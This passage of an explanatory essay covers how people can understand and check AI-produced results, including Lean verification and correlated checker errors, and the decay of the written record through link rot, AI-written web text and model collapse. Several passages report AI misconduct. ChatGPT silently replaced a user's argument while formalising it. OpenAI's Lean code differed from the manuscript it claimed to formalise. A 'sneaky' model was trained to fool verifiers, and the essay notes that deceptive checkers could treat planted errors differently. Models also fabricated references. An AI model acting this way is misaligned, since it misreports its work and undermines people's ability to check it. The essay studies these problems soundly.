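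AI systems can already help people read one another's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), about eight hours after Vakil posted the draft, several people had reported problems they had found in it with AI models.

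Not every proof necessarily has a short explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check almost 2,000 cases. Twenty years later other mathematicians cut this to 633, but nobody has found a proof that a person could check without a computer. The Riemann proof shrank by 99.6% in five days, but some machine discoveries may be more like the four-colour theorem, where the only known reason the theorem is true is that it holds in every case.

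### 93 years of reading

Suppose an expert needs three months to understand a family of results well enough to teach it, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. At that rate, the 372 families in the October release would take 1,116 months, or 93 years of one expert's time. The model took about three hours of computing per solution. If OpenAI published a similar batch every month, keeping up would take 1,116 experts working full time. They couldn't easily stand in for one another, because a specialist in prime numbers can't quickly take over a paper on quantum computing.

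AI could greatly shorten the job. At one week per family, the October release would need only about seven expert-years. People could also be selective. Mathematicians never read most of one another's papers, and digesting the most important tenth of the families would take about nine expert-years even at the slower rate. But somebody has to choose that tenth, and Gómez-Serrano complained that the machine's paper didn't help him do this. If the experts ask another machine to choose, they depend on its judgement about what is worth understanding.

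The number of experts could rise if mathematics departments rewarded people for explaining results as well as proving them. It could also fall if students concluded that the interesting work was over, as many mathematicians did about foliations.

### What chess and Go players learned

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Chess and Go players have had years to learn from machines that play better than they do, and researchers have measured some of the results.

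AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have, and to teach them to grandmasters. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that accompanied its choice of one line of play over another. They threw out patterns that also showed up in human games, and those that a second program couldn't learn from a few examples. For each remaining concept, they picked positions where it determined the best move. Four leading grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set.

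The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The researchers also picked concepts that were easy to teach, so the results can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters had to guess each idea from examples, with no explanation in words, and may have learned to find the right move for reasons quite unlike the machine's. Still, players near the limit of human ability seem to have learned something from a program that had never seen a human game.

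Researchers have much more data on Go. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, then improved clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and those moves were better than new moves had been before AlphaGo.

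Some of that improvement must come from memorization. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves from the years before and after strong programs became public. They found the largest gains early in the game, where a player can prepare at home and repeat what the program recommends. Younger players gained more than older ones. These studies also used a program to score the moves, so a player who copied programs without understanding them would still score well.

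The programs weren't always right, however. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without computer help during play. Researchers had trained a second program to look for weaknesses in the first, and it found that the Go program failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Pelrine learned the method by studying the second program's games, and he could explain why it worked. Professionals who accepted the top programs' judgement as correct had little reason to look for such a flaw.

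### Feeling that one understands

People can easily overestimate how much they have learned from a good explanation. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video about why calico cats are nearly always female. Some saw a lecturer who spoke fluently and looked at the camera, while others saw the same person stumble through the same script from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than the others did, but they remembered about the same amount. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, then write out how each one works. Most people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it.

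AI systems write fluently, so their readers are probably prone to the same mistake. A student could read an AI's account of Holtz's argument, find every sentence clear and believe that she understands the Riemann proof. A teacher could check by asking her which step would fail if the weights were different, or to explain the argument without the text. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study faced a similar test when they had to solve positions they hadn't seen before.

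A clear explanation can also have little to do with why the result is true. The Navier–Stokes manuscript and its Lean code contained different arguments, and it took a team of mathematicians to notice. A machine that writes a proof for the checker and an explanation for people could easily use a different argument in each. Asking several models, as Idrissi does, helps a little, but he warns that their errors aren't independent.

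### Biology and policy

Mathematicians reading the 2026 proofs had a large advantage because the ideas were mostly their own. The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the claimed Riemann proof in many ways a victory of human mathematics, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), because it relies on structures that people had built. A superintelligence might build its own structures, and people would then have to learn new concepts before they could start on the proof. The AlphaZero study suggests that people could learn some of these concepts, but chess is a small domain with simple rules.

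In biology, an AI system might correctly predict that a drug will work, but the reason might be thousands of small interactions between molecules, with no shorter explanation. A learner can check the answer to a chess puzzle in seconds, but a biologist would need an experiment, which could take months and give a noisy result. She does have one advantage over the mathematicians, which is that she can test the drug without understanding it. Doctors have used many effective drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked. It may therefore be easier to get usable methods in biology than in mathematics, but harder to reach full understanding.

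Policy is probably harder still. Suppose a machine recommends a pension reform and predicts its effects over forty years. An official can read the explanation, but she can't test her understanding by replaying the country's history without the reform, the way a Go player can return to move 30 and try something else. By the time the results come in, the population and the economy will have changed for other reasons. She would also need to know who loses under the reform and how much the machine assumed those losses matter, and she couldn't learn either from a correct forecast of the pension fund's balance.

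## How can people check results that machines produce?

An official who can't follow a machine's reasons for a pension reform may still be able to check whether its forecasts are right. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if a machine gives 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check, without trusting the machine or knowing how it found them.

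Proofs are also usually easier to check than to find. Checking a proof written out in full takes a limited number of steps. A computer could look for a proof by trying every possible one in turn, but Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that this is usually hopelessly slow and may never end if no proof exists.

Long proofs are still hard to check by eye, because one slip can ruin everything that depends on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October release because of a single wrong sign. The error invalidated a central argument in one paper, and the other two had used the same construction. AI systems write so well that such slips are hard to spot. The mathematician Emily Riehl's slides (Riehl, in *proof paradigm*) include a clearly written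 AI argument that reaches a false conclusion through one subtle error. She edits a journal in a field with long, technical papers, and is extremely concerned about having to referee proofs like this.

Some answers have no quick check. Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, but no calculation that simple can confirm that a drug has no rare side effects or that a bridge design is the cheapest possible.

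### What Lean checks

In formal verification, a small trusted program checks that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, discuss an elementary claim that makes a good example. It is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. Proving it in Lean involves four things:

1. The statement. Somebody writes the claim in Lean's language: for every real number x, if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.

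2. The definitions. The statement only means something if Lean has definitions of real numbers, powers and "≥". These come from Mathlib, a large library that Lean's users maintain together. A newer subject may need new definitions.

3. The proof. A person or an AI system writes an argument. Here, the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so their product can't be negative either.

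4. The trusted program. Lean breaks the argument into tiny logical steps, and a part of Lean called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

Lean's kernel is only several thousand lines long, so an expert can read it. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how, even if an AI system guessed it. People have found and fixed bugs in the kernel, and a machine that searches hard enough for something the kernel will accept might find another. This is a good reason to run a proof through several kernels written by different programmers, as the people who certified the Riemann proof did.

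A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and Lean's basic assumptions, as long as the kernel and the computer work properly. A person still has to read the statement and any definitions it relies on that others haven't examined. She should also look at the list of assumptions, which Lean prints on request. The list shows whether the author added assumptions or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without a proof.

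Somebody who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't have to read a 17-million-line proof of it in Lean. The hypothesis itself fits in a few lines, so that person can study those lines and the definitions they rely on, and ignore the rest.

Reading the statement takes care. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that this is one of the versions in the official description of the prize problem. But many mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid could break down without an outside force, and Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the version with a force a controversial loophole. Lean can't settle this dispute, because both versions are well-formed statements.

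Definitions can also mislead. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number with some property, but no number has that property. A person would call this a mistake. The standard Lean function for finding the smallest number returns 0 in this case, so Bastounis and colleagues could write code that Lean accepts as proof of a fact about a number that doesn't exist.

Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs because the work was so tedious. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week of full-time work. At that rate, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page manuscript would have taken one person more than three years, and probably much longer, since research papers are denser than textbooks. GPT-6 Astra produced and verified a formal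 version in 17 hours.

### A correct proof of a wrong argument

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. Bastounis and colleagues tested this on the claim about x³ − x² − x + 1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" containing a deliberate mistake and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The "proof" factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², with the square on the wrong bracket. The mistake is easy to check at x = 0, where the original expression is 1 and the false factorisation gives −1. The false version also wouldn't prove the claim, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

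ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it had put the square on the right bracket without being asked to. Lean had therefore checked a correct proof of a true statement, while the user's argument was still wrong. In a second example, the user's proof was correct, but the chatbot replaced it with a different one.

These substitutions are not surprising, because such systems usually write some code, run Lean, and revise the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the code follows the original argument. If that argument is wrong, a system can only get Lean to accept its code by departing from it.

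The same thing happened with the Navier–Stokes proof. One step in OpenAI's manuscript turns a function F into another function, and the proof needs a limit on how rough the new function can be. Mathematicians measure this with derivatives. The first derivative is how fast a function changes, the second is how fast that rate changes, and so on. The two versions of the step are:

manuscript: the first m derivatives of the new function are under control if the first m + 4 derivatives of F are

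code: the first m derivatives of the new function are under control if the first m + 5 derivatives of F are

The code therefore proves a weaker result, since it has to assume more about F. The manuscript and the code both break F down into waves and add up their contributions, but the code adds them up in a different way, which requires one more derivative of F. Bastounis and colleagues also examined an estimate about pressure, for which the code and the manuscript have different bounds and derive them differently.

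The team members who found a mismatch between OpenAI's written proof and its Lean code say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the code shows the theorem to be true. They object that the code can't be used to verify the written proof. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI explains the mismatch by saying its models may have found two distinct proofs.

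The missing derivative probably doesn't matter much in itself. The functions in this step are smooth, meaning they have as many derivatives as anyone needs, so assuming five instead of four may make no difference. People who formalise proofs by hand also change details when another route is easier in Lean. But OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper, so readers had reason to rely on it. Few people had checked the paper by hand, and Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins, told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof.

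Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They show that no program can always tell whether a number defined in a text exists. The argument is sound for the worst cases, but it would also apply to any fixed method that people followed. We can't use it to estimate how often an AI system will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

### Checking without proofs

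Most knowledge has no formal proof. Nobody can derive a vaccine's side effects from definitions, for example, so people need other ways to check such results. These methods differ widely in how much human expertise they use.

| Way of checking | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Repeat the experiment | Run it, and tell a false result from a botched attempt |
| Test predictions | Choose a fair test beforehand and make the measurements |
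| Ask independent experts | Understand the subject nearly as well as the author |
| Ask a separately built AI system | Find out how often it misses errors, and whether it makes the same ones |

Repeating an experiment is hard. In 2013, Timothy Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from important papers in cancer biology. After eight years they had repeated 50. None of the 193 was described fully enough for them to plan a repeat, so they had to ask the original scientists for more information. A machine could keep much fuller notes than people do, and robots could do much of the laboratory work. But if a repeat fails, someone with the experience of a working biologist has to work out whether the original claim was wrong or the repeat was flawed.

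People need to understand less of a machine's reasoning when they can compare its predictions with measurements. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and ask teams to predict them. In 2020 AlphaFold's predictions had a median score of 92 out of 100, which made them about as accurate as many experiments. Biologists could see that it worked even though nobody could explain how it arrived at each shape. They still needed skilled people to measure the proteins, and organisers to make sure that no team had seen the answers.

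For the pension reform, the official could ask the machine to predict next year's tax receipts and retirement ages, then compare the predictions with what happens. She would quickly lose trust in the machine if they were badly wrong. Even if they were right, the machine could still be wrong about the fortieth year, because a model can track a stable economy closely for a decade and fail when conditions change.

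Independent review by people takes the most expertise and can miss many errors. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses, and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. These were human mistakes in a paper of ordinary length. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's October manuscripts in his own field of number theory and found seven relevant. Only one had a formal proof, and he warned that the community would need time to accept the results.

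### Asking another machine

A second AI system can read much faster than Buzzard. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT they were worried about a particular step in the Navier–Stokes manuscript and asked it to look for discrepancies. In under three and a half minutes, it pointed out the difference between four and five derivatives and gave the relevant page and lines of code. People could then check those lines and see that it was right.

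A report that there are no errors is much less useful than one that points to an error, because it gives people nowhere to look. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified items. Lean had accepted the code, and other AI systems had done most of the checking that it matched the books. Experienced Lean users soon disputed Meta's claims. Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single formalised statement there without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the material on algebraic geometry and found that the AI had succeeded with the parts that were already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

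These comments cover only a few of the books, and Bastounis and colleagues chose them to support their argument. But they clearly show machines approving work that a competent person could see was wrong. The people who noticed the errors were volunteers with years of practice in Lean, whose skills would be hard to replace.

Checking results with separately built systems helps only if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If they fail independently, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second checker misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get through, and adding more checkers of the same kind may not help much. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly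 correlated errors even when different companies had built them, probably because they learn from much the same text.

Organisations can test AI checkers by planting errors. If a hospital inserts 100 known mistakes into the treatment plans it sends to two AI checkers, it will learn how many each one catches and how many get past both. But somebody has to invent mistakes like those a very capable machine would make, and people who no longer understand the subject can only think of crude ones. Deceptive machines could also treat the planted errors differently from their own.

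### Solutions for a weaker reader

Researchers have tried to train AI systems to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an experiment with school-level maths problems. They trained three models in turn:

- a small "verifier", which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones
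- a "helpful" model, which earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted
- a "sneaky" model, which earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted

After each round, the verifier learned from the sneaky model's tricks, so the helpful model had to write solutions that were clearly different from them. People then judged solutions under time pressure, and they judged the helpful model's work more accurately as the models' training went on. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check.

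But the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. The same training also made the sneaky model's errors harder for people to spot.

It is uncertain how well this method would work beyond school problems. The researchers used the problems' known answers to decide which solutions to reward, but an open research question has no known answer. The human readers also understood primary-school arithmetic, and a clearer solution is of little use to someone who lacks the basics.

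*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a follow-up from 2026, proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model learns only to solve problems. A second, called a translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker system can check, and must keep the answer the same. This division of labour is sensible if people only want to know whether the answer is right. But the translator has the same incentive as the systems that write Lean code to replace the original reasoning with something easier to accept. The reader would then have good evidence for the answer, but possibly no idea how the first model reached it.

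### What people must still inspect

If one machine checks another, people still have to decide whether to trust the checker, and adding a third machine only postpones that decision. Hardwig argued that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. For people to fill that role, they have to inspect some of the evidence themselves, though not all of it.

To check a machine's result, people have to understand the question it answers. In mathematics, this means being able to read the formal statement and its definitions. In medicine or policy, it means knowing the machine's goal and how success was measured. For example, an official who asks for a pension fund that never runs out of money may get a plan that is verified to meet that goal but pays pensioners almost nothing.

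People checking results also need access to some of the original evidence. A doctor who sees only a machine's summary of a trial has to trust the machine that wrote it. To check the summary, the doctor needs to examine the patients, or at least choose a few records at random and trace them back to a hospital. Somebody also has to understand the trusted proof-checking program well enough to write another one. People should set the tests for machine checkers themselves and keep the answers secret, because a machine's marking of its own test is weak evidence of how well it checks.

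All this takes far less effort than redoing the work, but it still requires experts. An undergraduate could learn to read the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but it took a committee of five physicists to work out what the formal theorem for Yang–Mills theory should claim. If a superintelligence invents new concepts, the definitions alone could run to hundreds of pages, and people could know for certain that a theorem was true without being able to tell what it was about.

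## What is happening to the written record?

A doctor can trace a machine's summary of a clinical trial back to the patients only if somebody kept the patients' records and those records are genuine. By 2026, many written records were disappearing, and machine-written text was getting mixed in with the rest. A few companies also held a growing share of new records, which outsiders couldn't read.

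### Dead links and deleted data

In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*. At a steady rate, that would mean losing just under 5% a year. But Pew also found that 8% of its pages from 2023 were gone by October of that year, which suggests that pages are most at risk when they are new. These losses also weaken other records, such as Wikipedia, where more than half of articles had at least one reference that linked to a missing page.

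A missing page isn't always lost knowledge. These counts treat a shop's old opening hours the same as a research report.

Governments also delete data on purpose. In early 2025, after the change of president, American agencies took thousands of web pages and datasets offline, including public health data. A court ordered the health agencies to restore some of them. Harvard's law library had copied more than 311,000 datasets from the government's catalogue, so much of the material survived as files.

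In May 2025 NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, stopped updating its database of disasters that had each cost at least a billion dollars, though the old figures stayed online. Adam Smith, the scientist who had run the database, rebuilt it at a non-profit called Climate Central, which relaunched it that October. Anybody could have saved a copy of the old figures, but adding new ones took someone who knew how to combine loss estimates from insurers and public agencies.

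### News sites that block the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has copied more than a trillion web pages since 1996. Anyone can read them through its Wayback Machine, including pages whose owners have since deleted or changed them. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that news publishers were blocking the Archive. The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* puts Nieman Lab's count at 241 news sites in nine countries. By May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States alone were limiting the Archive's access, according to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026).

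The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive without paying, though none had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened. Forbes, quoted in The Week, says there is evidence that companies train AI on the Archive's copies. SAN says there is none, but Forbes is probably closer to the truth. In 2023 the Washington Post analysed C4, a dataset Google had used to train language models, and found that the Wayback Machine ranked 187th among the dataset's 15 million sources. Archived pages have therefore ended up in training data, although this doesn't show that anyone used the Archive to get around a publisher's block.

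When a news site blocks the Internet Archive, the Archive can't make new copies of its articles. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) points out that publishers are generally happy to let paid databases such as ProQuest and LexisNexis index their articles. Much of the text should therefore survive for readers whose library subscribes, but it will be harder to check whether a newspaper changed a story after publishing it. The Guardian lets the Archive's crawlers in but keeps its articles out of the public Wayback Machine. This seems a better compromise than a full block, because the Archive could make those copies public later if the newspaper closed.

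### How much of the web is machine-written?

Two studies used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web about once a month, to estimate how many web pages are written or edited with AI, and got very different results. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 32.8% of English-only pages in August, and at about 24% of pages in all languages.

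Both teams relied mainly on the same detector, a program that looks for patterns typical of AI writing. It misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. If we know how often it does each, we can correct the raw count:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the second study, the detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text in tests. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web had hardly any AI text. At those rates, if the detector flagged 25% of pages, about 30% would contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with a second detector for English pages.

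Pew didn't correct its figure, but that explains little of the gap. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so assuming the same detection rate, the correction would raise 10% only to about 13%. The teams must have set up the detector or prepared the pages differently, since their false alarm rates also differ. The safest estimate is that between a tenth and a third of English pages contained AI text by mid-2026. Both studies found that the share was rising and was much lower on government and university sites than on .com sites.

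AI writing is more common on new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found it on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages that carry a date, which make up 10% to 15% of the sample, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on the method.

Scientists also use AI to write. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated in 2025 that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model. They inferred this from a sudden rise in words that language models use often, such as "delves".

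AI text can be accurate, and much of it is probably human writing that a machine tidied up. But readers lose provenance, the evidence of who or what made a record, when, and how it has changed since. If ten websites describe the same side effect of a drug, a reader may take them for ten separate reports when they could all come from one chatbot's mistake.

### References to papers that don't exist

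Language models also invent references with plausible titles and authors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles matched nothing even before chatbots, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 in the four collections they studied. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained when journals published the papers.

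A study in the Lancet found far fewer, with a total of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers over about three years, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues' method gives around 8,140 in biomedical papers for August 2025 alone. The Lancet study counted individual references judged to be fabricated, so it probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues' figure would include anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022. The true number is probably in between, but both studies found a steep rise. In the Lancet study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

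Expert reviewers also miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. The 53 papers were only about 1% of those accepted. *Testing Our Foundations* (Arnold, Camp and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 30 invented references in research on computing education and calls them "relatively rare in absolute terms".

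Invented references can spread, though one among fifty real ones may do little harm to a paper's argument. Google Scholar, a search engine for research, lists works that it has found only in other papers' references, so someone who looks up an invented paper may find an entry for it. Even Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers had consistently cited it, so an invention that enough authors copied would have passed their test.

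Software can find most references to nonexistent papers, since whether a paper exists is a yes-or-no question. Real papers cited for claims they don't contain are much harder to detect.

### Model collapse

New AI systems learn from text that older ones wrote, which can make rare knowledge disappear. Suppose a model learns from 100 sentences about a medicine, one of which mentions a rare side effect. It then writes 100 sentences of its own by picking from the originals at random, with repeats. A second model learns only from those. The chance that something has vanished after a single round depends on how common it was:

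| Sentences that mention it, out of 100 | Chance that none is left after one round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.003% |

Once no sentence mentions the side effect, later models in the chain cannot learn about it. After ten rounds, a fact that started in one sentence has disappeared in about five cases out of six. The models still write fluently about the medicine, so a reader would not notice that anything is missing.

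Language models can get worse when they are trained on text that earlier models wrote, a process called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it famous in 2024 by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, then training each new version on the previous version's output. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Keeping 10% of the original text in every round made the damage much milder.

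Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, if one round of copying adds an error e, then after n rounds:

- replacing the data gives an error of n × e, which grows without limit
- keeping everything gives at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × e, which never exceeds about 1.65e

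The second error stays small because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. In the medicine example, the original sentence about the side effect would always be there to learn from.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured the loss of rare words directly. Le trained a very simple language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then counted how many words outside the 1,000 most common were left in the training text after 12 rounds.

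| What each new model learned from | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 20% |
| The same, with 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| The same, with 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| All data from every earlier round | 100% |
| Only output that closely resembled a sample of the book | 2% |

The last row is the most worrying in practice because developers filter their training data to remove nonsense, and a filter that prefers typical text will also remove unusual text that is true. Random sampling alone explained the losses in the unfiltered rows almost exactly. A larger model, already trained on a great deal of other text, kept 59% of its rare words after ten rounds without fresh data, while sampling alone would have left 33%.

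Researchers disagree about how much machine text a model can tolerate in its training data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. It also cites a complaint that people use "model collapse" for several different failures. A model that stops improving is very different from one that produces nonsense. The leading models got better while AI text spread across the web, so they haven't collapsed as a whole.

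The loss of rare knowledge is harder to rule out, because a few forgotten facts hardly change an average test score. Simple counts can also mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image models partly on earlier models' pictures, after distorting some of them. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the pictures still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

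### Small languages

Like the rare side effect, a language with few speakers appears in little online text. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that this scarcity makes model collapse a particular threat to small languages and dialects. Developers who are short of text in a language may also supplement it with machine-written text, adding errors to the little they have.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that people who couldn't speak Greenlandic had filled the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia with machine translations, many of them nonsense. The language has fewer than 60,000 speakers, and AI systems often learn small languages from Wikipedia, so the errors could reappear in future machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the site, deleted most of the articles and eventually asked Wikipedia's language committee to close it, and the committee agreed.

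Nobody knows how common this is. The main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study caught only about 36% of the non-English AI writing in a test that used models from 2023. More than half of the study's non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered. The estimate that 17% of non-English pages contain AI text is therefore rough, and we can't infer anything about Greenlandic from it.

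### Text from before ChatGPT

Some people have started to collect text from before AI writing became widespread. The programmer John Graham-Cumming keeps a list of such collections, called Low-background Steel. The name refers to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is valuable for radiation detectors because it contains no fallout. His list includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. Robyn Speer, who maintained a widely used database of word frequencies, stopped updating it in 2024 because she thought AI text had made the web useless as evidence of how people write.

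Researchers already use these collections as a baseline. Visokay and colleagues could measure their detector's false alarms only because Common Crawl had kept pages from before 2022, and Zhao and colleagues needed old papers to know how many references fail to match for ordinary reasons. Developers can also use the collections as the original data that protects rare knowledge from model collapse.

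But old text goes out of date. In another of Le's experiments, models learned 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between rounds. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave outdated answers. A medical library from 2022 will likewise contain treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

The web of 2021 was already full of spam, errors and crude machine translation, and it had little text in small languages. A collection from that time preserves only what people put online, which leaves out most tacit knowledge and much ordinary local knowledge.

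### Records that only companies hold

Programmers who once asked questions on Stack Overflow now often ask a chatbot, which leaves the answers in private logs. In July 2025 OpenAI said that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. The company normally erases a conversation within 30 days if the user deletes it. That year a US court made it keep deleted conversations for several months as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. Privacy campaigners objected with good reason, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A public archive of everything would seriously violate people's privacy, but some of the material would be useful to everyone, such as thousands of failed attempts to fix the same bug.

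Research records raise fewer privacy problems. OpenAI's October release covered only a fraction of the mathematical problems its model had attempted. Mathematicians would benefit from knowing what failed on the others, but a company gains little by publishing its failures. Companies have also become more secretive about the models themselves. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about training data and other topics, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

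If machines make decisions, their logs may be the only record of why they made them. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, for at least six months. That may be long enough for a rejected job applicant who complains quickly, but it is far too short for something like a pension reform.

AI companies also own private copies of older records. According to a June 2025 court ruling, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and threw away the paper. The judge found this lawful. Other copies of most of these books surely exist, so humanity probably lost little, but the searchable library Anthropic made is closed to everyone else.

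### Reading damaged and forgotten records

AI has also made some unreadable old records readable. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum into charcoal, and they fall apart if anyone tries to unroll them. Researchers instead scan a scroll with X-rays, use software to trace and flatten its layers, and train an AI model to find ink. Papyrologists then read the text. In February 2024 three students won $700,000 for recovering more than 2,000 Greek characters from a closed scroll. The ink detector examines small patches of papyrus and has no model of the Greek language, so it can't fill in a likely word.

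Ithaca, a Google DeepMind program, fills gaps in Greek inscriptions with likely words. When DeepMind hid parts of known texts in 2022, historians restored them with 25% accuracy on their own and 72% with Ithaca's suggestions. The program alone was 62% accurate, so the historians' expertise still helped. Ithaca's suggestions come from patterns in other inscriptions, so they are least reliable where a text is unusual.

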